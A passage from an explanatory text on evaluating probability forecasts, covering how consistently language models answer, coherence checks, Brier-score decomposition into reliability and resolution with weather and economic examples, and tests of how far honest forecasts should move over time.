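On simpler problems, some current models hardly vary. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered four models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure payment of between 5 and 15 tokens. They put each choice to each model 50 times and estimated the sure payment that the model valued as much as the gamble. The standard deviation of this estimate between runs was at most 0.034 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, and 0.31 for Claude Opus 5. They also tried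 37 rewordings and set aside the most variable fifth of the results. The remaining estimates differed by up to 0.86 tokens for Opus 5 and by less than 0.01 for the others. The paper describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but its figures measure spread, so they show that Opus 5 was the least stable.

Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models answer more consistently because they calculate each option's expected value and choose the higher, which gives the same answer every time. This consistency doesn't show that a model's attitude to risk suits the user, and it may not carry over to longer tasks, where there is no simple calculation to repeat. Mikaelson and colleagues distinguish insensitivity to irrelevant details, which they consider generally desirable, from behaving the same way in different situations, which may be undesirable if the situations call for different attitudes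 to risk.

### Consistent wrong answers

Agreement between runs is often a sign that an answer is right. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents. When a model took at most two different sequences of actions in its ten runs on a question, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 41% to 65% when it took four or more.

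With a more forgiving grader, consistent behaviour went with higher accuracy even on hard questions. The stricter automatic grader had seemed to show the reverse, marking 52 of the 61 consistent cases on hard questions wrong. But it compared strings of text, and about 30% of those 52 were false negatives. For example, it rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". Removing the false negatives leaves about 36 wrong answers out of 61. Wrong answers were also common in this category by definition, because Mehta defined a hard question as one that the four models got right less than 40% of the time on average.

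The study still found that models behaved consistently but gave a wrong majority answer on 5.5% to 10% of all questions, depending on the model. Voting can't correct these mistakes. On a question with two options, taking the majority answer of five independent runs raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 68%, but lowers it to 32% if the model is right only 40% of the time. In Mehta's study, voting over three runs improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 2 percentage points, because an agent that takes a wrong step early tends to take it on every run.

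Disagreement was more useful as a warning. When three runs all agreed, which happened on 54% to 62% of questions, three of the models were right 87% to 88% of the time. This was 6 to 14 points better than their overall accuracy. The fourth, Gemini 3 Pro, gained only about a point. In a comparison of three models, disagreement between runs also predicted failures better than the models' stated confidence, which did little better than chance. To get a good Brier score for its confidence, a model should therefore lower that confidence when its runs disagree.

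More consistent models can also make more errors. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce something with a given property and later judge whether it had that property. For example, a model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, then answer the new question. Models that were more consistent on this test also reproduced more medical mistakes from a physician-validated set, even after the researchers controlled for medical knowledge.

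The evidence for this link is limited. It comes from comparing only ten models, and within a single model, greater consistency on a medical concept did not predict more mistakes about it. The link also became much weaker when the researchers left out one of their twelve tests, which measures whether a model endorses its own incomplete reasoning. The result is a reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone, but it doesn't show that making a model more consistent causes mistakes.

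### Why incoherent forecasts lose

Answers to different questions can also conflict when they rest on the same information. A set of forecasts is coherent if a single assignment of probabilities to the possible outcomes could produce all of them. The traditional argument for coherence is that incoherent forecasts expose a forecaster to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In the earlier election example, where both parties were given a 60% chance, a forecaster who bet at those odds would pay $1.20 for two tickets that together return at most $1.

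A language model that never bets can't lose money this way, but it still incurs a similar loss when an evaluator scores its forecasts. Suppose it gives the bill a 60% chance of passing and a 60% chance of failing. Its two Brier penalties add up to 0.52 whether or not the bill passes. If it had said 50% for both, they would have added up to 0.50. The second pair of forecasts dominates the first, meaning that its total penalty is lower in every possible outcome.

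Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. They also proved that no other set, coherent or not, dominates a coherent one. De Finetti had begun this work with the squared score, and Predd and colleagues extended it to every continuous proper score. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, shows that the theorem holds under a condition weaker than continuity.

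For the Brier score, the proof is geometric. One axis shows the forecast that the bill passes, and the other shows the forecast that it fails. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts form the line between them. The total penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the actual outcome. If the forecast lies off the line, moving it to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to both ends, by Pythagoras's theorem. With more questions, the line becomes a flat-sided shape whose corners are the possible outcomes, and the same argument applies. For other proper scores, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a measure that behaves similarly.

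The theorem applies only to the total penalty. If a model gives the bill a 0.5 probability of passing and a 0.6 probability of failing, changing these to the nearest coherent pair, 0.45 and 0.55, reduces the total by 0.005 whether or not the bill passes. But if it passes, the penalty on the first forecast rises from 0.25 to about 0.30, and all of the improvement comes from the second.

The theorem also allows some incoherent forecasts to be better than some coherent ones. If the evidence supports a 55% chance that the bill passes, a model that assigns 0.6 to passing and 0.5 to failing is incoherent but nearly right, and its expected score is much better than that of a coherent model that assigns 0.1 and 0.9.

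### Ten checks on forecasters

Coherence appeals to evaluators because they can test it before anyone knows the outcomes. As Paleka and colleagues recount, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed this approach in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) for questions whose answers nobody can yet grade. They found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 failed simple checks, such as whether forecasts for an event and its negation sum to 1. They measured most violations by size alone, so they treated the pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) as equally bad because each sum is off by 0.1.

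The arbitrage measure that Paleka and colleagues introduced treats such pairs differently. It is the largest improvement in the logarithmic score that a bettor could guarantee, whatever happens, by replacing the model's forecasts with coherent ones. For the pair (0.5, 0.6), the best replacement is about (0.45, 0.55), which guarantees a gain of 0.01. The guaranteed gain for (0.89, 0.01) is larger, about 0.057, because the logarithmic score is more sensitive near 0 and 1.

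The researchers tested language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama 3.1. They took one set of questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another from news articles. All the questions had known outcomes, so they could compare each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. The table gives the correlation between the two across forecasters, with inconsistency measured by arbitrage. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The last column shows whether a forecaster who answers 50% to everything would pass.

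| What the forecasts must satisfy | Site questions | News questions | 50% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | yes |
| Paraphrases get equal forecasts | 0.57 | 0.13 | yes |
| An event is no likelier than anything it implies | 0.51 | 0.21 | yes |
| P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 | yes |
| "P and Q" lies within the limits set by P and Q | 0.68 | 0.54 | yes |
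| "P or Q" lies within the limits set by P and Q | 0.14 | −0.24 | yes |
| "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 | no |
| P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 | no |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | no |
| P equals the weighted average of "P given Q" and "P given not Q" | 0.20 | −0.11 | yes |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

Answering 50% to everything satisfies seven of the ten rules. The probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 100%, paraphrases get the same answer, and any weighted average of 50% and 50% is 50%. This strategy fails where a rule multiplies probabilities, because 50% of 50% is 25%, and where the probabilities of two exclusive events must add up to a third forecast, because 50% plus 50% is 100%. On the news questions, the checks for the three rules it breaks have the three highest correlations with accuracy. This makes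 sense, since a model can pass the other checks by giving vague forecasts.

The correlations are only rough guides, because they compare at most 14 forecasters and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test unrelated to forecasting, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined arbitrage measure had only slightly higher correlations, at 0.62 and 0.49. A second measure in the paper, which compares each violation with the random error expected from a forecaster who estimates probabilities by sampling, reached 0.85 and 0.66.

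### Repairing inconsistent forecasts

If inconsistent forecasters are less accurate, making a forecaster more consistent might improve its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. For each question, their system also collected the model's forecasts on linked questions, calculated the coherent set of forecasts that a bettor would choose to replace them all, and returned the new forecast for the original question. They also repeated this process on the adjusted forecasts.

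The repaired forecaster became more consistent on the checks it used, but not reliably on others, and its accuracy did not reliably improve. This is compatible with the theorem of Predd and colleagues, which guarantees a better total score over all the linked questions, because the researchers scored only the original question. Averaging a forecast with the one implied by the forecast for the negated question should remove some noise, as averaging two runs does, but it leaves any error that the two forecasts share.

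Yuan, Alur and colleagues repeated the exercise with GPT-5.1 and compared several ways of using linked questions. GPT-5.1 was far from coherent, and its probabilities for an event and its negation typically added up to about 0.2 more or less than 1. Each method in the table changed the original forecasts, and negative numbers mean the forecasts improved.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of rules about sums |
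|---|---|---|
| Model trained to reconcile the forecasts | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without that training | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that achieved perfect coherence were the least accurate of the four. Averaging ten runs, which isn't designed to produce coherence, improved accuracy more than twice as much as replacing the forecasts with the nearest coherent ones. The trained model did best because it could read the reasoning behind each forecast. Without that reasoning, its improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%.

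In an example from the paper, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second event implies the first, so these forecasts can't both be right, and the nearest coherent pair is 45% for each. If the correct figures are 50% and 40%, this change improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong, although the combined squared error still falls. The two numbers alone aren't enough to tell which forecast to trust, but the reasoning and evidence behind them might be.

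### Noise and contradiction in newer models

Some of the inconsistency between linked answers comes from the same noise that makes repeated runs differ. If GPT-5.1's answers to negated questions are as noisy as its answers to the original questions, noise accounts for nearly half of its average squared violation of the negation rule. Averaging more runs would not remove the rest.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) measured the two parts separately in seven current models. In one type of question, a model reads reports about a claim and the track record of each source. It then gives the probability that the claim is true, the probability that a particular source is careful, and the probability of the claim in each case, if that source is careful and if it is careless. These probabilities must obey the last rule in the table of ten checks. The models answered each question in a separate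 conversation, so they could not adjust one answer to fit another. Potash asked some questions in three wordings and used the variation between wordings to estimate the noise.

The best models were almost fully coherent. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by 1.5 percentage points from the answers implied by its other probabilities, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 were equally inconsistent on average, with larger discrepancies equivalent to 6 or 7 points for a probability near 50%. GLM's discrepancies mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them, but much of Gemini's inconsistency persisted across wordings, so asking again would not remove it.

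Every question had an exact correct answer, so Potash could also test whether incoherence signals error. In each of the seven models, larger discrepancies went with larger errors (correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). Some correlation is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Which of two conflicting answers was more accurate depended on the model. For Gemini, the answer implied by its other probabilities was usually closer to the truth, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 the direct answer had the smaller average error. Making answers consistent by always moving both by the same amount would therefore suit neither model.

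Other recent results depend heavily on the choice of test. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a forecasting study, checked whether probabilities for different outcomes of the same event fitted together, and reported excellent results for most models. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that three of five models never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone, but all five got the order wrong in 28% to 33% of comparisons in which a larger dose should have had a larger effect. Results also depend on how the probability is read. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the open model Qwen3.8-27B violated the negation rule by 0.122 when it wrote its probability as a number, and by 0.293 when the researchers took the probability from the model's first word of output. Coherence scores can't be compared between studies unless the studies use the same questions and read the answers in the same way.

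### Checking a plan to update

The last of the ten checks, which Paleka and colleagues call expected evidence, bears most directly on updating. It is the weighted-average rule that Monday's forecasts for the bill satisfied. The conditional forecasts amount to a plan for responding to news.

The check doesn't penalise a model for planning to revise its forecast. On Monday the model gave both passage and committee approval a 40% chance, and planned to move its passage forecast to 70% after an approval and 20% otherwise. Planning to stay at 40% either way, or to move to 100% after an approval and 0% otherwise, would also have passed, because all three plans average 40% when weighted by the chance of approval. A model that plans to move to 70% after an approval and stay at 40% otherwise fails, because its planned forecasts average 52%, so it should have raised its forecast today.

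For the same reason, the check doesn't show whether the planned changes are the right size. A model that ignores the condition in every question passes perfectly. That may help explain the weak correlations with accuracy in the table, because some of the linked questions were barely related. One example is whether the space industry's annual revenue will exceed a trillion dollars if the Democrats win the House of Representatives. A sensible forecaster would barely change their forecast on that news, so the question can't distinguish them from a forecaster who never changes it.

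Potash reduces this problem by using only questions where the correct conditional probabilities differ by at least 0.10, and by scoring accuracy as well as coherence. A model that ignores the condition can still be coherent on these questions, but its conditional answers will be wrong.

The check also covers only the model's stated plan, so a tester still has to compare that plan with the forecast the model makes after the committee's decision. The two should match only if the decision is the only relevant news that week. If a party leader has also come out against the bill, a model that departs from its plan may be updating correctly.

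## Splitting a forecast score into reliability and resolution

A model that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten coherence checks. If half of the events happen, it is also perfectly calibrated, but it gives likely and unlikely events the same probability. *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (Murphy, 1973) splits the Brier score into three parts: calibration, how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and a part that the forecaster can't affect.

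### Murphy's three terms

The evaluator first groups together all forecasts with the same stated probability. Suppose every forecast in a group is P, and a fraction f of the group's events happen. The average penalty in the group is

f(1 − P)² + (1 − f)P² = (P − f)² + f(1 − f).

This is the algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper, with the observed frequency in place of the forecaster's belief.

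The evaluator then averages over the groups, weighting each by its size. Let o be the frequency of the event across all the forecasts. The average of f is o, and the average of f² is o² plus the average of (f − o)². The average of f(1 − f) is therefore o(1 − o) minus the average of (f − o)², which gives

Brier score = average of (P − f)² − average of (f − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first term, reliability, is zero if every stated probability matches the observed frequency, so a high value means poor reliability. The second term, resolution, is zero if events happen equally often in every group. Higher resolution improves the score by lowering it. The third term, uncertainty, depends only on the outcomes and is largest, at 0.25, when half of the events happen.

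Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that the terms can also be calculated from the Brier scores of three sets of forecasts: the original forecasts, recalibrated forecasts that replace each stated probability with the observed frequency in its group, and a constant forecast of o. Reliability is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the originals, which is what recalibration could gain. Resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the constant forecast, and uncertainty is the constant forecast's score.

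### Three forecasters and the same events

Suppose half of the events have a true chance of 0.9 and the other half a true chance of 0.1, so half of all the events happen. The table shows three ways of forecasting them.

| Forecasts | Reliability term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Constant, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
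| Shrunk, 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The constant forecaster is as reliable as the honest one but has no resolution. The shrunk forecasts are the ones the partial mover made in the earlier comparison when the consistency penalty had a weight of 1. Events given a 70% chance happen 90% of the time, so the reliability term is 0.2², or 0.04. Resolution is the same as the honest forecaster's because the two groups contain the same events.

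Anyone with enough past forecasts can learn to read 0.7 as 0.9 and 0.3 as 0.1, which restores the honest score of 0.09. This doesn't work for the constant forecasts, because any such rule must replace every 0.5 with the same number. Zhu and Ebert, in a guide to forecast verification, say that statistical correction can always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves a general version of this, splitting the expected score into one part that recalibration reduces to zero and another that stays the same however the forecasts are relabelled.

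Shrinkage is harder to repair when forecasters start from different forecasts. With a penalty weight of 1, the best report is halfway between the old report and the new belief. A report of 0.6 could come from a forecaster who moved from 0.5 to a belief of 0.7, or from one who moved from 0.3 to a belief of 0.9. If the two cases are equally common, 80% of these events happen, so a reader who sees only the new report should treat 0.6 as 0.8. That scores 0.16 on average, compared with 0.15 for honest reports, and the difference of 0.01 is lost resolution. An evaluator who kept the old reports could recover it by grouping the forecasts by both the old and new reports.

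### Rain forecasts that needed recalibrating

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The share of runs in this ensemble that produce rain serves as a probability of rain. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) compares this method with three others on 86 one-day-ahead forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016. The uncertainty component of the score was 0.244 for all four methods.

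| Method | Brier score | Reliability term | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Climatology, based on past years | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Statistical model without weather simulation | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

The ensemble had the second-best resolution of the four methods, but its reliability was so poor that it scored worse than a constant forecast at the observed frequency would have. On days when it forecast a chance of rain between 40% and 81%, it rained 48% of the time. Perfect recalibration would have improved its score to 0.200, better than any of the four methods achieved, but nobody could have known the right adjustments before the season ended.

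The actual correction removed most of the reliability problem but reduced resolution from 0.044 to 0.030. The measure of resolution that Dimitriadis and colleagues used depends only on how the forecasts rank the days, so the correction must have changed that ranking.

Larger samples show the same difference between reliability and resolution. *Physics-based vs. data-driven 24-hour probabilistic forecasts* (Walz, Knippertz and colleagues, 2024) evaluated one-day-ahead rain forecasts across the northern African tropics for nine monsoon seasons, about 830 days at each point on the map. Climatology had the best reliability and the worst resolution. The raw ensemble had the worst reliability, which statistical correction fixed. A neural network had a much better Brier score than climatology or the raw ensemble because of its higher resolution, improving on climatology by up to 40% in some places.

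Weather forecasts also lose resolution the further ahead they are made. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) examined forecasts of daily rainfall in Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich from 2007 to 2017, using a score that extends the Brier score to amounts of rain. Scores were worse five days ahead than one day ahead because resolution declined. The raw ensemble again had high resolution and poor reliability.

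The split helps to explain why current studies of AI weather models disagree. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with ECMWF's main physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind in 2022, using forecasts from 708 start times for one to ten days ahead. The physics-based model generally did best when the score covered only occasions on which a record occurred, but it did worst at longer horizons when the score also penalised false alarms.

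Biegert and colleagues then split the second score and found that resolution was similar for all the models, though consistently slightly worse for one AI model, Pangu-Weather. Most of the difference in score came from reliability. The physics-based model forecast 52% more heat records than occurred, while the AI models forecast 40% to 63% fewer. These forecasts were single values rather than probabilities, and the score penalised a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, so the size of the reliability gap partly reflects that weighting.

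### Economic forecasts that ran out of information

Economic forecasts more often fail on resolution. The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks American economists each quarter how likely GDP is to fall in that quarter and each of the next four. *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lahiri and Wang, 2006) separates reliability from resolution in the Brier score of the average answer for 1968 to 2004, when GDP fell in 20 quarters.

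| Quarters ahead | Number of forecasts | Brier score | Reliability term | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 0.079 | 0.015 | 0.057 | 0.121 |
| 1 | 142 | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.031 | 0.122 |
| 2 | 141 | 0.115 | 0.014 | 0.021 | 0.123 |
| 3 | 140 | 0.123 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.123 |
| 4 | 135 | 0.127 | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.122 |

Resolution was more than 80% lower for forecasts four quarters ahead than for forecasts of the current quarter, while the reliability term hardly changed. At three quarters ahead, the economists did no better than a constant forecast of 14%, the period's average chance of decline, and at four quarters they did slightly worse. Their average forecast at four quarters was 18% whether or not GDP fell in the target quarter.

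Judged only on reliability, the forecasts made three quarters ahead ranked best and those for the current quarter ranked second to last. The forecasts also passed Lahiri and Wang's formal calibration test at every horizon, with the smallest discrepancy at four quarters. The long-range forecasts also varied least over the years. Those made four quarters ahead had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the current quarter.

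The difference is large for someone who needs warning of a recession. To be warned of 90% of the declines, they would have had false alarms in 16% of the other quarters using the current-quarter forecasts, and in 91% using the four-quarter-ahead forecasts. In a later version of the paper, *Evaluating Probability Forecasts for GDP Declines Using Alternative Methodologies* (2012), Lahiri and Wang no longer describe the short-range forecasts as well calibrated, but they still find that only forecasts up to two quarters ahead have significant skill.

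The Bank of England's forecasts lost resolution in a similar way. The Bank published them as fan charts, which show a range of possible outcomes that widens over time. Galbraith and van Norden (2009), in *Calibration and Resolution Diagnostics for Bank of England Density Forecasts*, used the charts to calculate the probability that inflation would not exceed the Bank's target and the probability that annual GDP growth would be below 2.5%. Their data run to mid-2008 and contain at most 62 inflation forecasts and 44 growth forecasts for each horizon. The table shows the results for charts that assumed constant interest rates, with resolution as a percentage of its maximum, the uncertainty term.

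| Quarters ahead | Inflation: reliability term | Inflation: resolution | Growth: reliability term | Growth: resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 80% | 0.066 | 19% |
| 2 | 0.017 | 50% | 0.107 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.020 | 22% | 0.151 | 13% |
| 6 | 0.013 | 13% | 0.069 | 1% |
| 8 | 0.002 | 2% | 0.045 | 2% |

The inflation forecasts failed on resolution, which almost disappeared by eight quarters ahead, although their reliability was best at that horizon. The growth forecasts failed on both. When the charts implied a high probability of weak growth, weak growth was uncommon. Since uncertainty can't exceed 0.25, resolution equal to 19% of it lowers the Brier score by at most 0.048, while poor reliability raises the score by 0.066. Poor reliability also outweighs resolution at the other horizons, so a constant forecast at the observed frequency would have scored better than the growth forecasts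 at every horizon.

With so few forecasts, the growth figures are imprecise. Galbraith and van Norden found clear evidence of some resolution in the inflation forecasts up to seven quarters ahead, but they found it in the growth forecasts only for the current quarter and, barely, the next. A 2024 review by Ben Bernanke recommended that the Bank of England stop using fan charts but continue to communicate uncertainty, according to *Anchors aweigh*, a Bank working paper.

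### Bins and small samples

Murphy's formula needs groups of identical forecasts, but many models rarely give the same probability twice. So evaluators usually divide the probability scale into bins and treat each forecast as equal to the average forecast in its bin. The three terms then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score of the original forecasts because, as Siegert explains, they describe the bin averages.

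Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose a bin covers forecasts from 0.5 to 1. Half of them are 0.6, for events that happen 80% of the time, and half are 0.8, for events that happen 60% of the time. The average forecast and the overall frequency are both 0.7, so the bin looks perfectly reliable, although every forecast in it is wrong by 0.2.

Narrow bins contain too few forecasts. When Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the corrected ensemble's 86 forecasts against observed frequencies, the plot changed drastically depending on whether they used 9, 10 or 11 bins. With ten bins, each contains fewer than nine forecasts on average. If the true chance is one half, the observed frequency in a bin of that size typically misses it by 17 percentage points through luck.

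This luck makes honest forecasters look unreliable. If a group contains n forecasts, all with the same honest probability P, the average squared gap between P and the observed frequency is P(1 − P)/n. The group's weight in a sample of N forecasts is n/N, so the group adds an average of P(1 − P)/N to the reliability term, whatever the group's size. With ten groups, 86 forecasts and probabilities near one half, an honest forecaster would have an expected reliability term of about 0.029 instead of zero.

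Luck inflates resolution too. If every forecast is different and has its own group, each group's observed frequency is 0 or 1, and even random numbers get the maximum resolution. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that splitting a sample's score therefore overestimates what recalibration could achieve.

Dimitriadis and colleagues developed a method called CORP that chooses the groups automatically. It sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and starts with each in its own group. Whenever a group has a higher observed frequency than the next group up, CORP merges the two, repeating this until the frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise.

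Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to four events, and only the second and fourth happen. The observed frequencies are 0, 1, 0 and 1. Because the second is higher than the third, CORP merges them and assigns both events a recalibrated probability of 0.5. The Brier score is 0.2 for the original forecasts, 0.125 for the recalibrated ones and 0.25 for a constant forecast of 0.5. The reliability term is therefore 0.2 − 0.125 = 0.075, and resolution is 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125.

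CORP's terms always add up exactly and are never negative. CORP also gives no credit for forecasts that point the wrong way. A forecaster who says 0.1 whenever the true chance is 0.9, and 0.9 whenever it is 0.1, has a resolution of 0.16 under Murphy's formula, because the two groups have different frequencies. With a large sample, CORP would merge the groups and give a resolution of zero. CORP doesn't remove the optimism of small samples, because it recalibrates the forecasts with the same outcomes it uses to score them. According to Biegert and colleagues, few methods yet exist for putting error margins on the terms.

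Bröcker proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that every strictly proper score, not only Brier's, splits into the same three parts. Under the logarithmic score, the shrunk forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 have a reliability term of 0.116, a resolution of 0.368 and an uncertainty of 0.693, for a total of 0.116 − 0.368 + 0.693 = 0.441. As with the Brier score, recalibration would remove the reliability term and leave the resolution unchanged.

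### What calibration error leaves out

Expected calibration error is similar to the reliability term but doesn't square the gaps, and it doesn't measure resolution. In the example with true chances of 0.9 and 0.1, the error is zero for both the honest and the constant forecasts, and 0.2 for the shrunk ones. An evaluation that reported only this number would therefore rank the constant forecasts above the shrunk ones, even though the shrunk ones have about half the Brier score and a simple relabelling would make them as good as the honest ones.

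Adding a stability measure makes the ranking worse. The constant forecaster never revises, so it now ranks first outright, with perfect calibration and stability, despite having the worst Brier score of the three.

*Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) notes that a forecaster using a randomised strategy can achieve calibration over a long sequence of forecasts without knowing what produces the outcomes, or even how often the events happen. *Calibeating* (2022) concludes that evaluators should identify expertise by the Brier score rather than by calibration. It also proves that a simple procedure can adjust another forecaster's numbers as they arrive, using only past outcomes, and in the long run remove the calibration error without losing resolution.

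Brier scores alone are hard to compare between sets of questions, because the uncertainty term differs. The economists' four-quarter forecasts had a lower (better) score than the statistical rain model, 0.127 against 0.206, but the economists did worse than a constant forecast and the rain model did better. An AI evaluation can avoid this confusion by publishing all three terms, or at least the score of a constant forecast on the same questions.

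A model can have high resolution without responding to news. Suppose there are two equally large categories of questions, and events happen 90% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other. A model that knows only these two rates has a resolution of 0.16, even if it never reads anything new. Siegert recommends a more demanding reference than the overall average when an easily available forecast already captures such patterns. In his example of 27 summers of European temperature forecasts, resolution fell from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees when he replaced the long-run average with a forecast based on the previous summer. If a model answers the same question on several dates, its first answer could serve as the reference, so that only the information it added later would count.

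## How far an honest forecast should move over time

A model that answers the same question on several dates can add information only by revising its forecast. Nobody can know the size of an honest revision before the news arrives, but Bayes' rule fixes the average revision and, given the forecasts, the average squared revision. An evaluator can check both averages without knowing what the news was.

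### Why revisions should average zero

Suppose a forecaster gives an event A the probability P(A) and is waiting for one of several possible pieces of news, which can include hearing nothing. After news s, Bayes' rule gives

P(A, given s) = P(s, given A) × P(A) ÷ P(s).

Multiplying both sides by P(s) and adding up over every possible s makes the left side the average future forecast, weighted by how likely each piece of news is. The right side becomes P(A) times the sum of P(s, given A), and that sum is 1 because some piece of news must arrive. The expected future forecast therefore equals the present one, which is called the martingale property. The expected-evidence check applies this property to a model's stated plans, and the tests below apply it to the forecasts the model later makes.

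*Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) describes what the property means for a doctor estimating a patient's risk. Once the doctor has accounted for a test result, the estimate does not systematically drift further in the same direction. If it did, the doctor should have moved it further at once.

An honest forecast can still rise several times in a row. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of a politician who will win an election unless he commits a gaffe first. If he has a 10% chance of a gaffe in each of the last three weeks, his chance of winning starts at 73% and rises to 81%, 90% and 100% if he avoids one each week. The forecast rises this way 73% of the time and falls to zero the other 27%, so its expected change is zero. A run of revisions in one direction on a single question therefore doesn't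 prove an error.

### Movement equals the fall in uncertainty

Let p be the present forecast and p′ the next one. The uncertainty of a forecast is p(1 − p), which is also the expected Brier score of an honest report. Because the average of p′ is p, the expected squared revision is

E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − 2p × p + p² = E[p′²] − p².

The expected fall in uncertainty is

p(1 − p) − E[p′(1 − p′)] = p − p² − p + E[p′²] = E[p′²] − p².

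On average, the squared revision equals the fall in uncertainty. In the earlier example, the belief starts at 0.5 and is equally likely to move to 0.9 or 0.1. Either way, the squared revision is 0.16, and uncertainty also falls by 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09.

For an honest forecaster, the average squared revision equals the average improvement in the Brier score. A squared consistency penalty with a weight of 1 therefore cancels the benefit of updating, which is why the honest and static forecasters tied at that weight.

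No uncertainty remains once the outcome is known, so the expected total of all squared revisions, including the last one to 0 or 1, is p(1 − p), where p is the opening forecast. This holds whether the news arrives in one piece or in hundreds. The bill's forecast opens at 40%, so the expected total is 0.24, and the committee's decision accounts for 0.06 of it on average.

### Testing for too much or too little movement

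Augenblick and Rabin turn this identity into a test. They average the squared revisions over many forecasts and divide the result by the average fall in uncertainty. An honest forecaster should have a ratio close to 1. A ratio of 1.2 means that the forecasts moved 20% more than the forecaster's growing certainty justifies.

A forecaster's record on a single question is sometimes enough to suggest that the forecast moved too much. An honest forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.07, which is roughly what thirteen swings between 30% and 70% would produce. But one question isn't enough to show that a forecast moved too little, because an honest forecast may approach certainty in tiny steps, as the politician's did.

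Augenblick and Rabin first applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers moved their forecasts 20% too much. This habit lasted, at least among frequent forecasters, whose excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with their excess in the second half. Errors in reporting could explain the result only if they had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points at a belief of 50%, which the researchers consider implausible.

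Play-by-play forecasts from the baseball site Fangraphs, by contrast, moved 7% too little across 11,753 games, even though they were well calibrated. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair, from 286,257 sporting events, moved 4.6% too much, or 1.2% after the researchers removed very small trades. The Betfair average was this close to balance partly because prices overreacted early in the events and underreacted later.

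Ratios can be much further from 1 than these. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) applied the test to a national survey of wage expectations and found five times as much movement as the fall in uncertainty justified.

When a forecast is revised from p to p′, squared movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). This difference is positive when the forecast moves back towards 50% and negative when it moves away, so the test measures how predictably forecasts return towards 50%. If p is 0.5, the difference is always zero, so a forecaster who always moved from 50% to 75% would pass until the outcomes were known.

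The table shows the test results for the three forecasters compared earlier, who all start at 0.5. The partial mover, produced by a squared penalty with a weight of 1, reports 0.7 or 0.3 after the news.

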